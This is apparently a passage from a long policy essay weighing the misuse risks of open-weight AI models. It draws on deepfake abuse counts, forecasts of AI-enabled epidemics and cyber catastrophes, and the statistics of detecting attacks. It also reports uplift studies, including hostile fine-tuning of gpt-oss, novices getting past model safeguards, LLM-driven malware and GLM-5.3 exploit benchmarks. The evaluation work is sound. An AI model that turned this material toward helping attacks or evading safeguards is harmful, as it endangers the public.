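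The insurance claims also end in 2024, before anyone could download a model trained to find software vulnerabilities. Such a model could help an attacker cause large losses without a worm. *Building Resilience in Cybersecurity* (2022) separates losses that spread by contagion, as NotPetya's did, from losses that share a single cause. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled many firms' computers at once without spreading between them. An attacker who found a flaw in equally popular software could hit as many firms. Money is also an incomplete measure of harm, because an attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people while costing insurers relatively little.

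### Two releases with the same average

Suppose that release A of an open model causes one unit of harm to each of 100,000 people every year. Release B causes no harm in most years, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an event that does 100 million units of harm. Both releases average 100,000 units of harm a year, since the average for B is 100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000.

After four years, roughly the time since Stable Diffusion came out, A has caused 400,000 units of harm and has a long list of victims. The probability that B has caused no harm is 0.999^4, or about 0.996. Most people would then call B harmless, and the few who disagreed would have no incident to point to. Even after a thousand years, B would have a better than one in three chance of having caused no harm.

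A and B have the same average harm, but they also differ in how well people can respond. Police, charities and courts can deal with A's victims as they come, even if they do it badly now, and can improve with practice. If B's event happens, 100 million units of harm arrive together and may overwhelm the hospitals or networks that people would need to recover. Someone who cares about recovery as well as the average has a reason to fear B more, though someone who puts more weight on known victims than on possible ones has a reason to deal with A first.

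### The division runs through both kinds of model

A's harm is happening now, and a policy designed only around B would abandon the people A hurts. In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes a similar point about terrorism. He notes that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and urges AI companies to consider a threat's probability as well as its magnitude. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. AI could help attackers with all three. An attack on the scale of Oklahoma City is far worse than any one deepfake and far smaller than a pandemic, and the two-release example doesn't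 include harms of that size.

A single piece of fabricated media could also cause very large harm. A fabricated video of a head of state announcing an attack could set off a panic or a military response, and a cloned voice could authorise an enormous transfer of money. Frightened people or linked markets would then spread the damage. No known deepfake has caused damage on the scale of NotPetya, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who on average gave a 12.8 per cent chance that false or misleading information from AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. That category includes unintended errors, in text as well as pictures, so the estimate is only a loose guide to the risk from deepfakes.

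Most misuse of language models resembles the recorded misuse of generative media. A scammer who uses a model to write convincing messages still has to reach victims and take money from them one at a time. Misuse is better classified by how the harm grows than by the type of model, since both image models and language models can cause harm that grows one victim at a time and harm that reaches many people at once.

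| How the harm grows | Image, voice and video models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Each act harms one person or a few | Sexual deepfakes, scams with cloned voices | Phishing messages, romance fraud, harassment |
| One act can spread or set off a chain of events | A forged video that starts a panic or a conflict | Self-spreading malware, an engineered pathogen |

The media record is a reasonable guide to language-model scams, since both belong in the first row. It is almost no help in judging the second row, even for video. Therefore, a language model too weak to help with anything in the second row raises no special worry about single events, and a developer's estimate of what the model can do matters more than whether it produces words or pictures.

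### What forecasters expect

There is no record of AI-enabled epidemics from which to calculate their probability, so researchers ask people to estimate it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey that put similar questions to 77 people before and after they learned the result of a laboratory trial with novices. Righetti built a model from six quantities, including how many people have the skill to make a virus, how many would try and how many the authorities would stop. He then had six experts and five forecasters review it and supply their own figures.

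| Forecast | Event | Yearly chance | Yearly chance if models help far more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Epidemic of human origin with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median of all respondents | The same, or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% (middle half of answers: 0.005% to 1%) | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| Righetti | Epidemic that a lone attacker or very small group causes | 0.15% (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
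| Righetti's reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The first two rows include laboratory accidents, and the conditions in the last column differ between studies. Even so, the central estimates are close together, though the ranges are very wide. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the upper-quartile estimate of the likelihood of an outbreak was 200 times the lower-quartile estimate. After respondents learned that novices with language models had done no better in the trial than novices without them, the median fell to 0.2 per cent and the spread of answers narrowed.

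Agreement among medians is weak evidence that they are right. The 1.5 per cent in the first row is the estimated risk if a model could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers put the risk at 1.5 per cent from then on, yet the later panel still gave 0.3 per cent. The two panels differed, but the gap suggests that people find it hard to connect a test score to the chance of an epidemic.

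Estimates also differ greatly by professional background. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biorisk expert gave a 1 per cent chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen, while the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of prediction, gave 0.01 per cent. The survey by Saeri and colleagues gave a much higher figure, a 21 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, or 12 per cent if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. However, it used a much lower threshold than extinction, counting a $100 billion loss or a million deaths as catastrophic. Its organisers describe the figures as expert belief, not real-world frequencies. Its many co-authors include Stephen Casper and Brian Tse, who hold strong views on open models.

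### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

Someone who multiplies a guessed probability by a vast loss can justify almost any rule. If a model has a one in a billion chance each year of killing all eight billion people, the average toll is eight deaths a year. If the chance is one in a million, the toll is 8,000. Nobody has evidence that could show which guess is closer, so whoever chooses the number can determine the policy. Someone who wants a model released can use the same method by imagining a tiny chance that it leads to a cure that saves a billion lives.

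This objection defeats arguments that depend on one-in-a-billion odds of extinction, but it has less force against the biological forecasts. A yearly chance of 0.3 per cent amounts to about 3 per cent over a decade, which is the sort of risk governments already plan for. Righetti's model also breaks the judgement into parts that critics can dispute separately. A sceptic who thinks far fewer people would attempt an attack can lower that number and see how the result changes.

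The objection does expose a gap in the forecasts. A decision about release depends on the marginal risk of publishing the weights, and none of these figures isolates it. The Forecasting Research Institute's study comes closest. Experts put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if companies also had to keep the weights of the most advanced models closed and protect those models against attempts to get round their safeguards, and if DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. The estimates don't show how much of the reduction comes from closed weights and how much from DNA screening. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes calibration, meaning a check of such estimates against what actually happens, as an unresolved challenge.

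### Evidence that would move each side

A breakdown of losses from language-model misuse by size of incident would help show how far the remedies Casper and Kamachee propose carry over from images. If many small frauds account for most losses, the obstacles that deter casual makers of deepfakes should work here too, but if the worst 1 per cent of incidents do, those obstacles would not prevent most of the harm.

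Kapoor and colleagues ask for proof of added risk, and a laboratory trial could provide it before any attack. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the novice trial with newer models. If 25 per cent of the people using a model completed the tasks and 5 per cent of those without one did, the median forecast probability of a large outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3 per cent. Either result in a real trial would provide the measurement that earlier studies of biological risk lacked.

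Those who think the media record is a poor guide to catastrophe should change their minds if there turns out to be a limit on how much damage the largest events can do. For cyberattacks, the evidence would be several more years of insurance claims, from a period when attackers had strong open models, showing that losses above a few billion dollars become rarer with size much faster than a power law predicts. For biology, it would be repeated trials in which novices with the best available models still did no better than novices with only an internet connection.

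## Whether the harm would be seen in time

Insurance claims can show how much harm language models do only if people notice the misuse and connect it to a model. Misuse of image and video models has been easier to notice than to trace to a model. An attack planned with a language model may look like an accident or a natural outbreak, and even investigators who know it was deliberate may never learn which tools the attacker used.

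### Why people can count media abuse

Anyone who finds a sexual deepfake has found evidence of the harm, and hotlines collect complaints from people who recognise themselves in one. Researchers can also search for the tools by name, because people who adapt image models for pornography label them so that others can find them.

Even so, researchers can measure the trade only on sites where they can count the material. Kamachee and colleagues explored more than 50 websites, apps, chat servers and Telegram groups, but most did not show a usable number of search results. Their figures cover six Reddit forums, Civitai and an archive of Civitai, and the rest of the trade may differ.

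### What the counts measure

The longest series comes from the CyberTipline, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's (NCMEC) system for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation. In May 2026, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page counted 1.5 million reports involving generative AI for 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. Amazon's AI services had sent 1.1 million of them, almost three quarters, and none of Amazon's reports contained actionable information. By August, NCMEC had restated the total as more than 400,000, apparently by leaving out Amazon's reports.

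In about half of the remaining 400,000 reports, NCMEC could not tell how anyone had used AI. Some 145,000 concern people who used AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file without a written prompt, and 30,000 concern attempts to generate new material from an uploaded file and a prompt. Another 12,000 concern abuse images that companies found in training data. Only about 7,000 concern people who generated or possessed AI-made abuse imagery. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cautions that the number of reports is not the number of unique victims or images. NCMEC's closest figure to a count of victims is the more than 275 children it knows offenders directly victimised with AI-made material in 2024 and 2025.

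The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline whose analysts look for abuse imagery online, counts the files it has examined. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reported 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025, up 14 per cent from 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third, so either offenders or the analysts' attention had moved to video. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

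Counting the same material in a different unit gives a different trend. The increase in IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) is in the number of reports that contained AI imagery, and one report can contain many files. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* uses a further measure, children's own complaints to Report Remove, a service through which British children can ask for help with sexual images of themselves. Those figures include ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

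| What people counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CyberTipline reports involving generative AI (NCMEC) | 67,000 | over 400,000, or 1.5 million with Amazon's | – |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery (IWF) | 193 | 491 | – |
| Realistic AI videos (IWF) | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| British children's reports of faked or edited images (CADE Project) | – | 397 | 420 |

All four series rise, and different people compiled them by looking in different places. This is good evidence that the abuse is growing, though the series are a poor guide to how much of it there is.

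### What stays out of the counts

Most of the abuse reported to the CyberTipline is reported because a company saw it. The 30,000 attempts to generate material from a prompt, for example, came to light because the service's operator could see what users asked for. A person who runs an open video model at home sends no request to anyone, so hotlines learn of the result only if that person shares it or the police seize the computer.

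Much of the harm from nudifier apps is also hidden. Kamachee and colleagues cite research by Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, which found that 34 providers of such services drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Only the operators could know how many pictures those visitors made, which may range from none to hundreds each, and they have no reason to publish it. A woman whose classmate or colleague keeps a fake nude of her on his phone may never find out. A hidden picture may do less harm than a published one, but he could later share it or use it to blackmail her.

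People also fail to identify AI-made material that they already have. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of the files they received as AI-made. The companies that sent in files had marked about 11,000 that way, although the reporting form had included an option for it since October 2023.

### Four years from release to law

People saw the harm early but responded late. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew published their warning within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025, 33 months after the release. It made knowingly publishing intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, a federal crime. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way of removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, a duty that took effect 45 months after the release. The European Union's ban on nudification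 apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, more than 51 months after the release (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*).

Some lawmakers acted sooner. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to fakes in 2019, and England and Wales made sharing such fakes a specific offence in January 2024. But the problem is older than Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues date the spread of nudification tools from 2017, and the wait was longer if measured from then.

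The argument that image models are a poor guide to catastrophe assumes that the harms from media models were quickly visible. They were, but governments were still slow to act. A late law against deepfakes still protects people who would otherwise have become victims. But when a harm spreads by itself, people have to act before it grows too large. An outbreak whose new cases double every five days goes from one new case to about a million in 100 days. Governments showed in 2020 that they can act much faster in an emergency than they did on deepfakes, but they have to recognise the emergency first.

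### How people learn about misuse of language models

A language model's answer usually stays between the model and the user. The victim of an attack sees any malware the model helped to write, but sees only the results of any planning it helped with. Cui and colleagues could estimate which model had produced a deepfake by running the file through a detector. No comparable test can reliably show that a model helped to write a program, let alone that it helped someone choose a target.

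Much of what the public knows therefore comes from companies that run closed models and can read their own logs. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft described cutting off five hacking groups linked to governments. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity two months earlier and traced it to the group. It could then ban the accounts, warn the targets and publish the attackers' methods. Nobody can do this when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

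*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Lambert's point that most publicly recorded attacks involve closed models. This could be because attackers have preferred closed models, which are generally stronger and easier to use, or because investigators find misuse where there are logs to read. Either explanation would produce much the same public record.

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) gives a reason to expect the second effect to grow. Saxe writes that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for and block them, and that attackers can train open models further to make them more useful for attacks. He wants more open releases. But if he is right about the attackers, the number of known cases could fall while misuse rises, because the attackers would have moved to models that nobody monitors.

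The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much a developer's involvement can help in tracing an attack to a model. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reported that the intruders were OpenAI's own models, so the company could account for them. If someone had been running an open model from a rented server, Hugging Face's logs would still have recorded the intrusion, but there might have been no one who could identify the model.

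### Open models in malware and plots

Investigators have nonetheless found attackers using open models, mostly where the attacker left the model's name in the code. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. The malware sent requests to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and ran the commands that came back. It reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so even this use of an open model passed through a company's computers.

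A month later the security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model locally. ESET had identified the model correctly and had not claimed to see the ransomware used in an attack, but many people assumed criminals had made it. It was a research prototype from New York University. Mistakes like this inflate the count of open-model misuse, but misuse probably goes uncounted far more often, because an attacker can use a model to write code in advance and leave no trace of the model in the finished program.

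In August 2026 researchers at the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. "Open-source" may describe only the agent, which is a program that lets a model carry out a task step by step, and not the model inside it. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), users of Russian-language hacker forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions are weaker evidence because they show interest, and some of them may be boasting.

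Plots against people come to light differently, often when police search a suspect's devices. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist content, has tracked more than 30 cases in which AI gave operational help in a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. These totals do not separate open models from closed ones, and the deaths might have happened without AI. The totals also lag behind events, because many cases become public only with an arrest or trial. Even so, the cases show that violent misuse of AI has already happened.

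### Attacks that people took for something else

In September and October 1984, 751 people in and around the small town of The Dalles, Oregon, got salmonella poisoning. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had contaminated restaurant salad bars as a test of a plan to keep local people from voting in a county election. Doctors noticed the outbreak promptly and health officials traced it to the salad bars, but the officials thought poor hygiene among restaurant workers was the most likely cause. A local congressman accused the group but got little support. Officials did not establish that the poisoning was deliberate until about a year later, after the group's leaders fell out and Rajneesh accused his lieutenants. Investigators then found a matching strain in the group's laboratory.

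The Soviet Union hid a worse case for much longer. In April 1979 anthrax spores accidentally escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was part of a secret weapons programme, and officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected the laboratory within a year, yet when Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to American scientists in 1988, some found it plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that, on a single day, the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

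Neither case closely matches an AI-assisted attack. A lone attacker can't silence doctors as the Soviet state did, and laboratories can now compare strains by their DNA in days, which would have helped in Oregon. But in both cases people saw the illness long before they knew its cause, and this could easily happen again. Scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19 after almost seven years. If a language model helped someone start an epidemic, hospitals would notice it, but governments might argue for years about whether it was deliberate and might never learn that a model had contributed.

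Victims notice some cyberattacks sooner than others. Companies that NotPetya hit in June 2017 knew within hours that they had been attacked, though the White House did not publicly blame Russia until the following February. Spies have good reason to stay hidden. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software, and about 18,000 customers installed them. Nobody outside the operation noticed for most of the year. An extortion gang has to make itself known to its victims to collect payment, so researchers will learn about AI-assisted extortion sooner than about AI-assisted espionage.

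### The silence after GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August 2026. On 29 September, in Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned that the model could build working attacks on its own and that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious users could do. A week later, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the ability that made people afraid of Claude Mythos, yet there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk. Blanco went further, writing that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October.

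Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a month of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October". He largely stood by his argument, but he admitted that he was nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He also collected earlier predictions, including podcast host Rob Wiblin's in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert regards the fear of open models as a falsifiable prediction and expects it to prove false.

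October's events don't settle the matter. Lambert mentions an increase in reported hacks and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he considers that industry a poor guide because thieves have robbed it so often. Audits with closed models from OpenAI and Google found the month's best-known flaws, which were in the programming language PHP, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). An attacker could have exploited those flaws with any model or without one.

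The later evidence about GLM-5.3 itself comes from controlled tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. A test like this shows what an attacker might do with the model, but it doesn't answer Lambert's question of what attackers have done.

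### What zero events can show

Suppose that serious attacks with a model happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in t years is

P(none) = e^(−λt)

To find the highest rate that fits the silence reasonably well, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for λ. Since ln 20 is about 3, the result is

λ ≈ 3 / t

If a period of length t passes with no attacks, the 95 per cent upper bound on the attack rate λ is 3 / t, because at any higher rate a silence that long would happen less than one time in twenty. If people detect an attack and trace it to the model only a share d of the time, known attacks occur at the rate dλ, and the bound on λ rises to 3 / (dt).

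About 100 days, or 0.274 years, passed between the end of August and early December 2026. If nobody traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in that time, the upper bound on the rate is 3 / 0.274, or about 11 attacks a year. If people would have traced only half of such attacks, the bound is about 22. When Lambert wrote on 6 October, after roughly 40 days, the absence of traced attacks was compatible with more than two serious attacks a month.

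| Length of silence | Upper bound if people trace every attack | If they trace half | If they trace one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 27 a year | 55 a year | 274 a year |
| 100 days | 11 a year | 22 a year | 110 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year | 6 a year | 30 a year |
| 10 years | 0.3 a year | 0.6 a year | 3 a year |

These bounds are the highest rates consistent with no traced attacks, and the likeliest rate may be far lower. They count against the most alarming predictions. If GLM-5.3 had caused a serious attack every week on average, there would have been about 14 in 100 days. The chance of no traced attacks in that time would be less than one in a million if people traced every attack, below one in a thousand if they traced half, and about 24 per cent if they traced one in ten. The strength of Lambert's point therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

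The lack of reported harm is much weaker evidence about rare, very large attacks. Johansmeyer lists 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, a little under one a year. If GLM-5.3 added enough new ones to double that rate, and investigators traced every added one to the model, the chance of seeing none of them in 100 days would still be 79 per cent. Someone who had thought it equally likely that the model had doubled the rate and that it had added nothing should now put the chance of a doubling at about 44 per cent, down from 50. For biology, the lack of reported harm is almost no evidence at all. Bringing the upper bound on the annual risk of a large man-made epidemic down to the 0.3 per cent that forecasters gave would take a thousand years without one.

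Assuming a constant rate also makes the lack of reported attacks look more reassuring than it is. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, so the rate probably starts low and rises. Attacks also take time to surface. If a typical intrusion becomes public after two months, 100 days without a reported attack count as only about 40, and the upper bound goes back up to 27 a year. Saxe also argues from the lack of visible harm, but over a longer period. He notes that AI has for several years been good at writing the deceptive messages behind many break-ins and that "the sky has not fallen". The longer record strengthens his case, but victims rarely know whether a person or a model wrote the message that fooled them.

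### How to make the silence informative

Waiting lengthens the period of observation, and better monitoring increases the share of attacks that are recognised. Knowing that share is just as important as increasing it, because an absence of reported attacks means little if nobody can say how often attacks go unrecognised.

Investigators could estimate d, the share of attacks using open models that are identified as such, by comparing two lists of incidents. Suppose the police link 30 attacks to open models, insurers link 20, and 10 attacks appear on both lists. The police found 10 of the insurers' 20, so they probably find about half of all attacks, and the true number is around 60. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. It works only if the lists are independent, and famous attacks tend to end up on both, which makes detection look better than it is. Security teams could also run authorised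 attacks with known models and see how often investigators identify the model correctly without being told.

Both methods need someone to record the tools. Police could note which models they find on seized computers, and firms that respond to break-ins could do the same in every report. Decoy servers would also help, since their owners can watch an attack from the beginning. SC Media UK reported in October 2026 that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers through the PHP flaws, when nobody had reported mass attacks. Companies that rent out open models could keep logs and look for abuse as closed developers do, though many customers choose open models for privacy and would resent it. None of this would reveal what people do with a model on their own hardware.

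For biology, health authorities could routinely sequence samples from patients and sewage, which would reveal an unusual pathogen earlier and might show signs of engineering. That would shorten the kind of delay that occurred in Oregon and Sverdlovsk, but it would help only after a release. Failed attempts are more common than successful attacks, so they offer a better chance of learning about the danger before an attack succeeds. DNA suppliers could report suspicious orders, and prosecutors could publish what arrested plotters had asked a model and whether the answers had helped. A few dozen such cases would be better evidence about the danger than many years without an epidemic.

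## How many steps lie between the model and the harm

A model's answer may help an attacker a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what else the attacker has to get right. Someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague needs a photograph, an app and a minute or two, and then only has to send the picture to somebody. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work, check that the result is dangerous and release it in a way that infects people. Good advice from a language model is wasted if the person fails at any of these steps.

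Deepfakes also depend on several people's work, but the developer, the host, the modifier and the app builder finish their work before the user arrives. When a user asks a language model how to build a weapon, most of the work comes after the answer. Some crimes with generated media fall in between, since a fraudster with a cloned voice still has to persuade someone to pay.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993. Nobody caught the disease, because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. It also made the nerve agent sarin, with which it killed several people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. One mistake undid the whole anthrax plot. That mistake came partly from a lack of knowledge, and a good adviser might have caught it, so the failure is less reassuring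 than it is usually taken to be.

### What help at one step is worth

Suppose an attack has n steps, and p_i is the chance that the attacker gets through step i after getting through all the earlier ones. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

If a model raises one of these chances from p to p′ and leaves the others unchanged, it multiplies P by p′ / p. Since p′ cannot exceed 1, help at that step can multiply P by at most 1 / p. The model can therefore add little at a step the attacker would almost certainly have passed without it.

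The figures below are invented.

| | Planning | Materials | Production | Delivery | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Model gives perfect help with planning | 100% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Model gives moderate help with production | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 4% |

Perfect help with planning raises the chance by a quarter, while imperfect help with production, the bottleneck, raises it tenfold. Amodei and his critic at Forward Future disagree about which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. If the hard part is hands-on skill, a model could answer every question about pathogens correctly and barely change the chance.

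The same formula explains why easy tools for faking nudes had such a large effect. Anyone could find a photograph of a classmate and post a picture, but making a convincing fake took skill with Photoshop until one-click tools such as DeepNude (2019) appeared. Making the fake was the only hard step, so these tools removed nearly every obstacle to the harm.

The formula covers a single attempt. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which considers how smaller wars could increase the danger from AI, breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of successful attacks. It argues with more confidence that such wars would raise the success rate than that they would raise the other two. A model could plausibly raise the number of attempts as well, by convincing people that they could do something they had thought impossible.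 Even if most of these attempts failed, some would still hurt people.

### Biology on a computer

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much the model could contribute to an attack. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, contests in which a player breaks into a prepared system.

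The altered version of gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both biology and cybersecurity. gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Testing a model after hostile training is the right way to judge an open release, because the developer has to assume that somebody will train it that way. But the test measures how good the model's help is, not whether a person could use that help to make anything. The comparison with rival models also dates quickly, and the finding that a model was unremarkable in August 2025 is little guide to the open models of late 2026.

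Two studies published in 2026 tested human participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people without expertise eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants worked entirely on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had attempted four of the eight sets, and novices with models outperformed them on three of those.

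This is a large effect, and two details make it more worrying. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Also, 89.6 per cent of the novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The second finding also weakens the case against open weights in particular, because it suggests people could already get much of this help from models with safeguards.

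### Biology at the bench

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took place in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and its five tasks together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

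Only four of the 77 participants with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core of the workflow, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. Participants with models did somewhat better at four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, though even that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the intermediate stages of each task.

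The models helped people get through more of the steps but did not increase the number who finished. We would expect this if the models helped with the easier steps and not the limiting one, but the trial was too small to be sure. A rough calculation from the completion rates gives a 95 per cent interval for the effect of using a model, from a fall of nine percentage points in the completion rate to a rise of six. A six-point rise would nearly double a novice's chance of finishing. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

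Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An advantage of 1.4 at each of three successive steps would make success at the whole chain about 2.7 times as likely. If the lower end of the interval applied at each step, the attacker would have less than half the original chance of success. If the upper end applied, the chance would be 18 times the original. Uncertainty about each step therefore grows along the chain, which is one reason why forecasters' answers to questions about epidemics vary so widely.

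The difference between the two studies is probably the most useful evidence on this question. Knowing more of the right answers helped a great deal with writing answers but much less with keeping cells alive. Small errors can ruin hands-on work, and a novice may not notice them and so never mention them to the model.

Newer models could narrow that gap, since the participants used models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a RAND Corporation study by Brent and McKelvey from December 2025, which found that models could guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial's result, because the study assessed the guidance and the trial measured what novices managed to do with it. A model that could watch the work through a camera and point out mistakes would address the weakness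 the trial exposed. Commercial laboratories that carry out experiments to order could also do the lab work for novices, though they can check their customers, as DNA suppliers can.

### From a flaw to a working attack

Cyberattacks also take several steps, but none requires manual skill. An attacker finds a flaw in a program, writes an exploit (code that uses the flaw to take control), gets into a network, moves from machine to machine, and steals or destroys something. A language model can attempt every step and cheaply retry those that fail.

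Finding the flaw is often not what limits an attacker. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that a large fraction of real harm comes from flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched, and that the patch itself guides an attacker to the bug. In those cases the attacker still needs a working exploit. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic worried most that Claude Mythos Preview could do this work, turning flaws into building blocks and joining them into complete attacks.

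Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 show the same division. Baptista and Chen report that the model narrowly beat Mythos 5, a later model in Anthropic's series, on CyberGym, the test of finding and confirming flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. With six hours to work, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

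Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview from April and found them much closer, as *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on that set.

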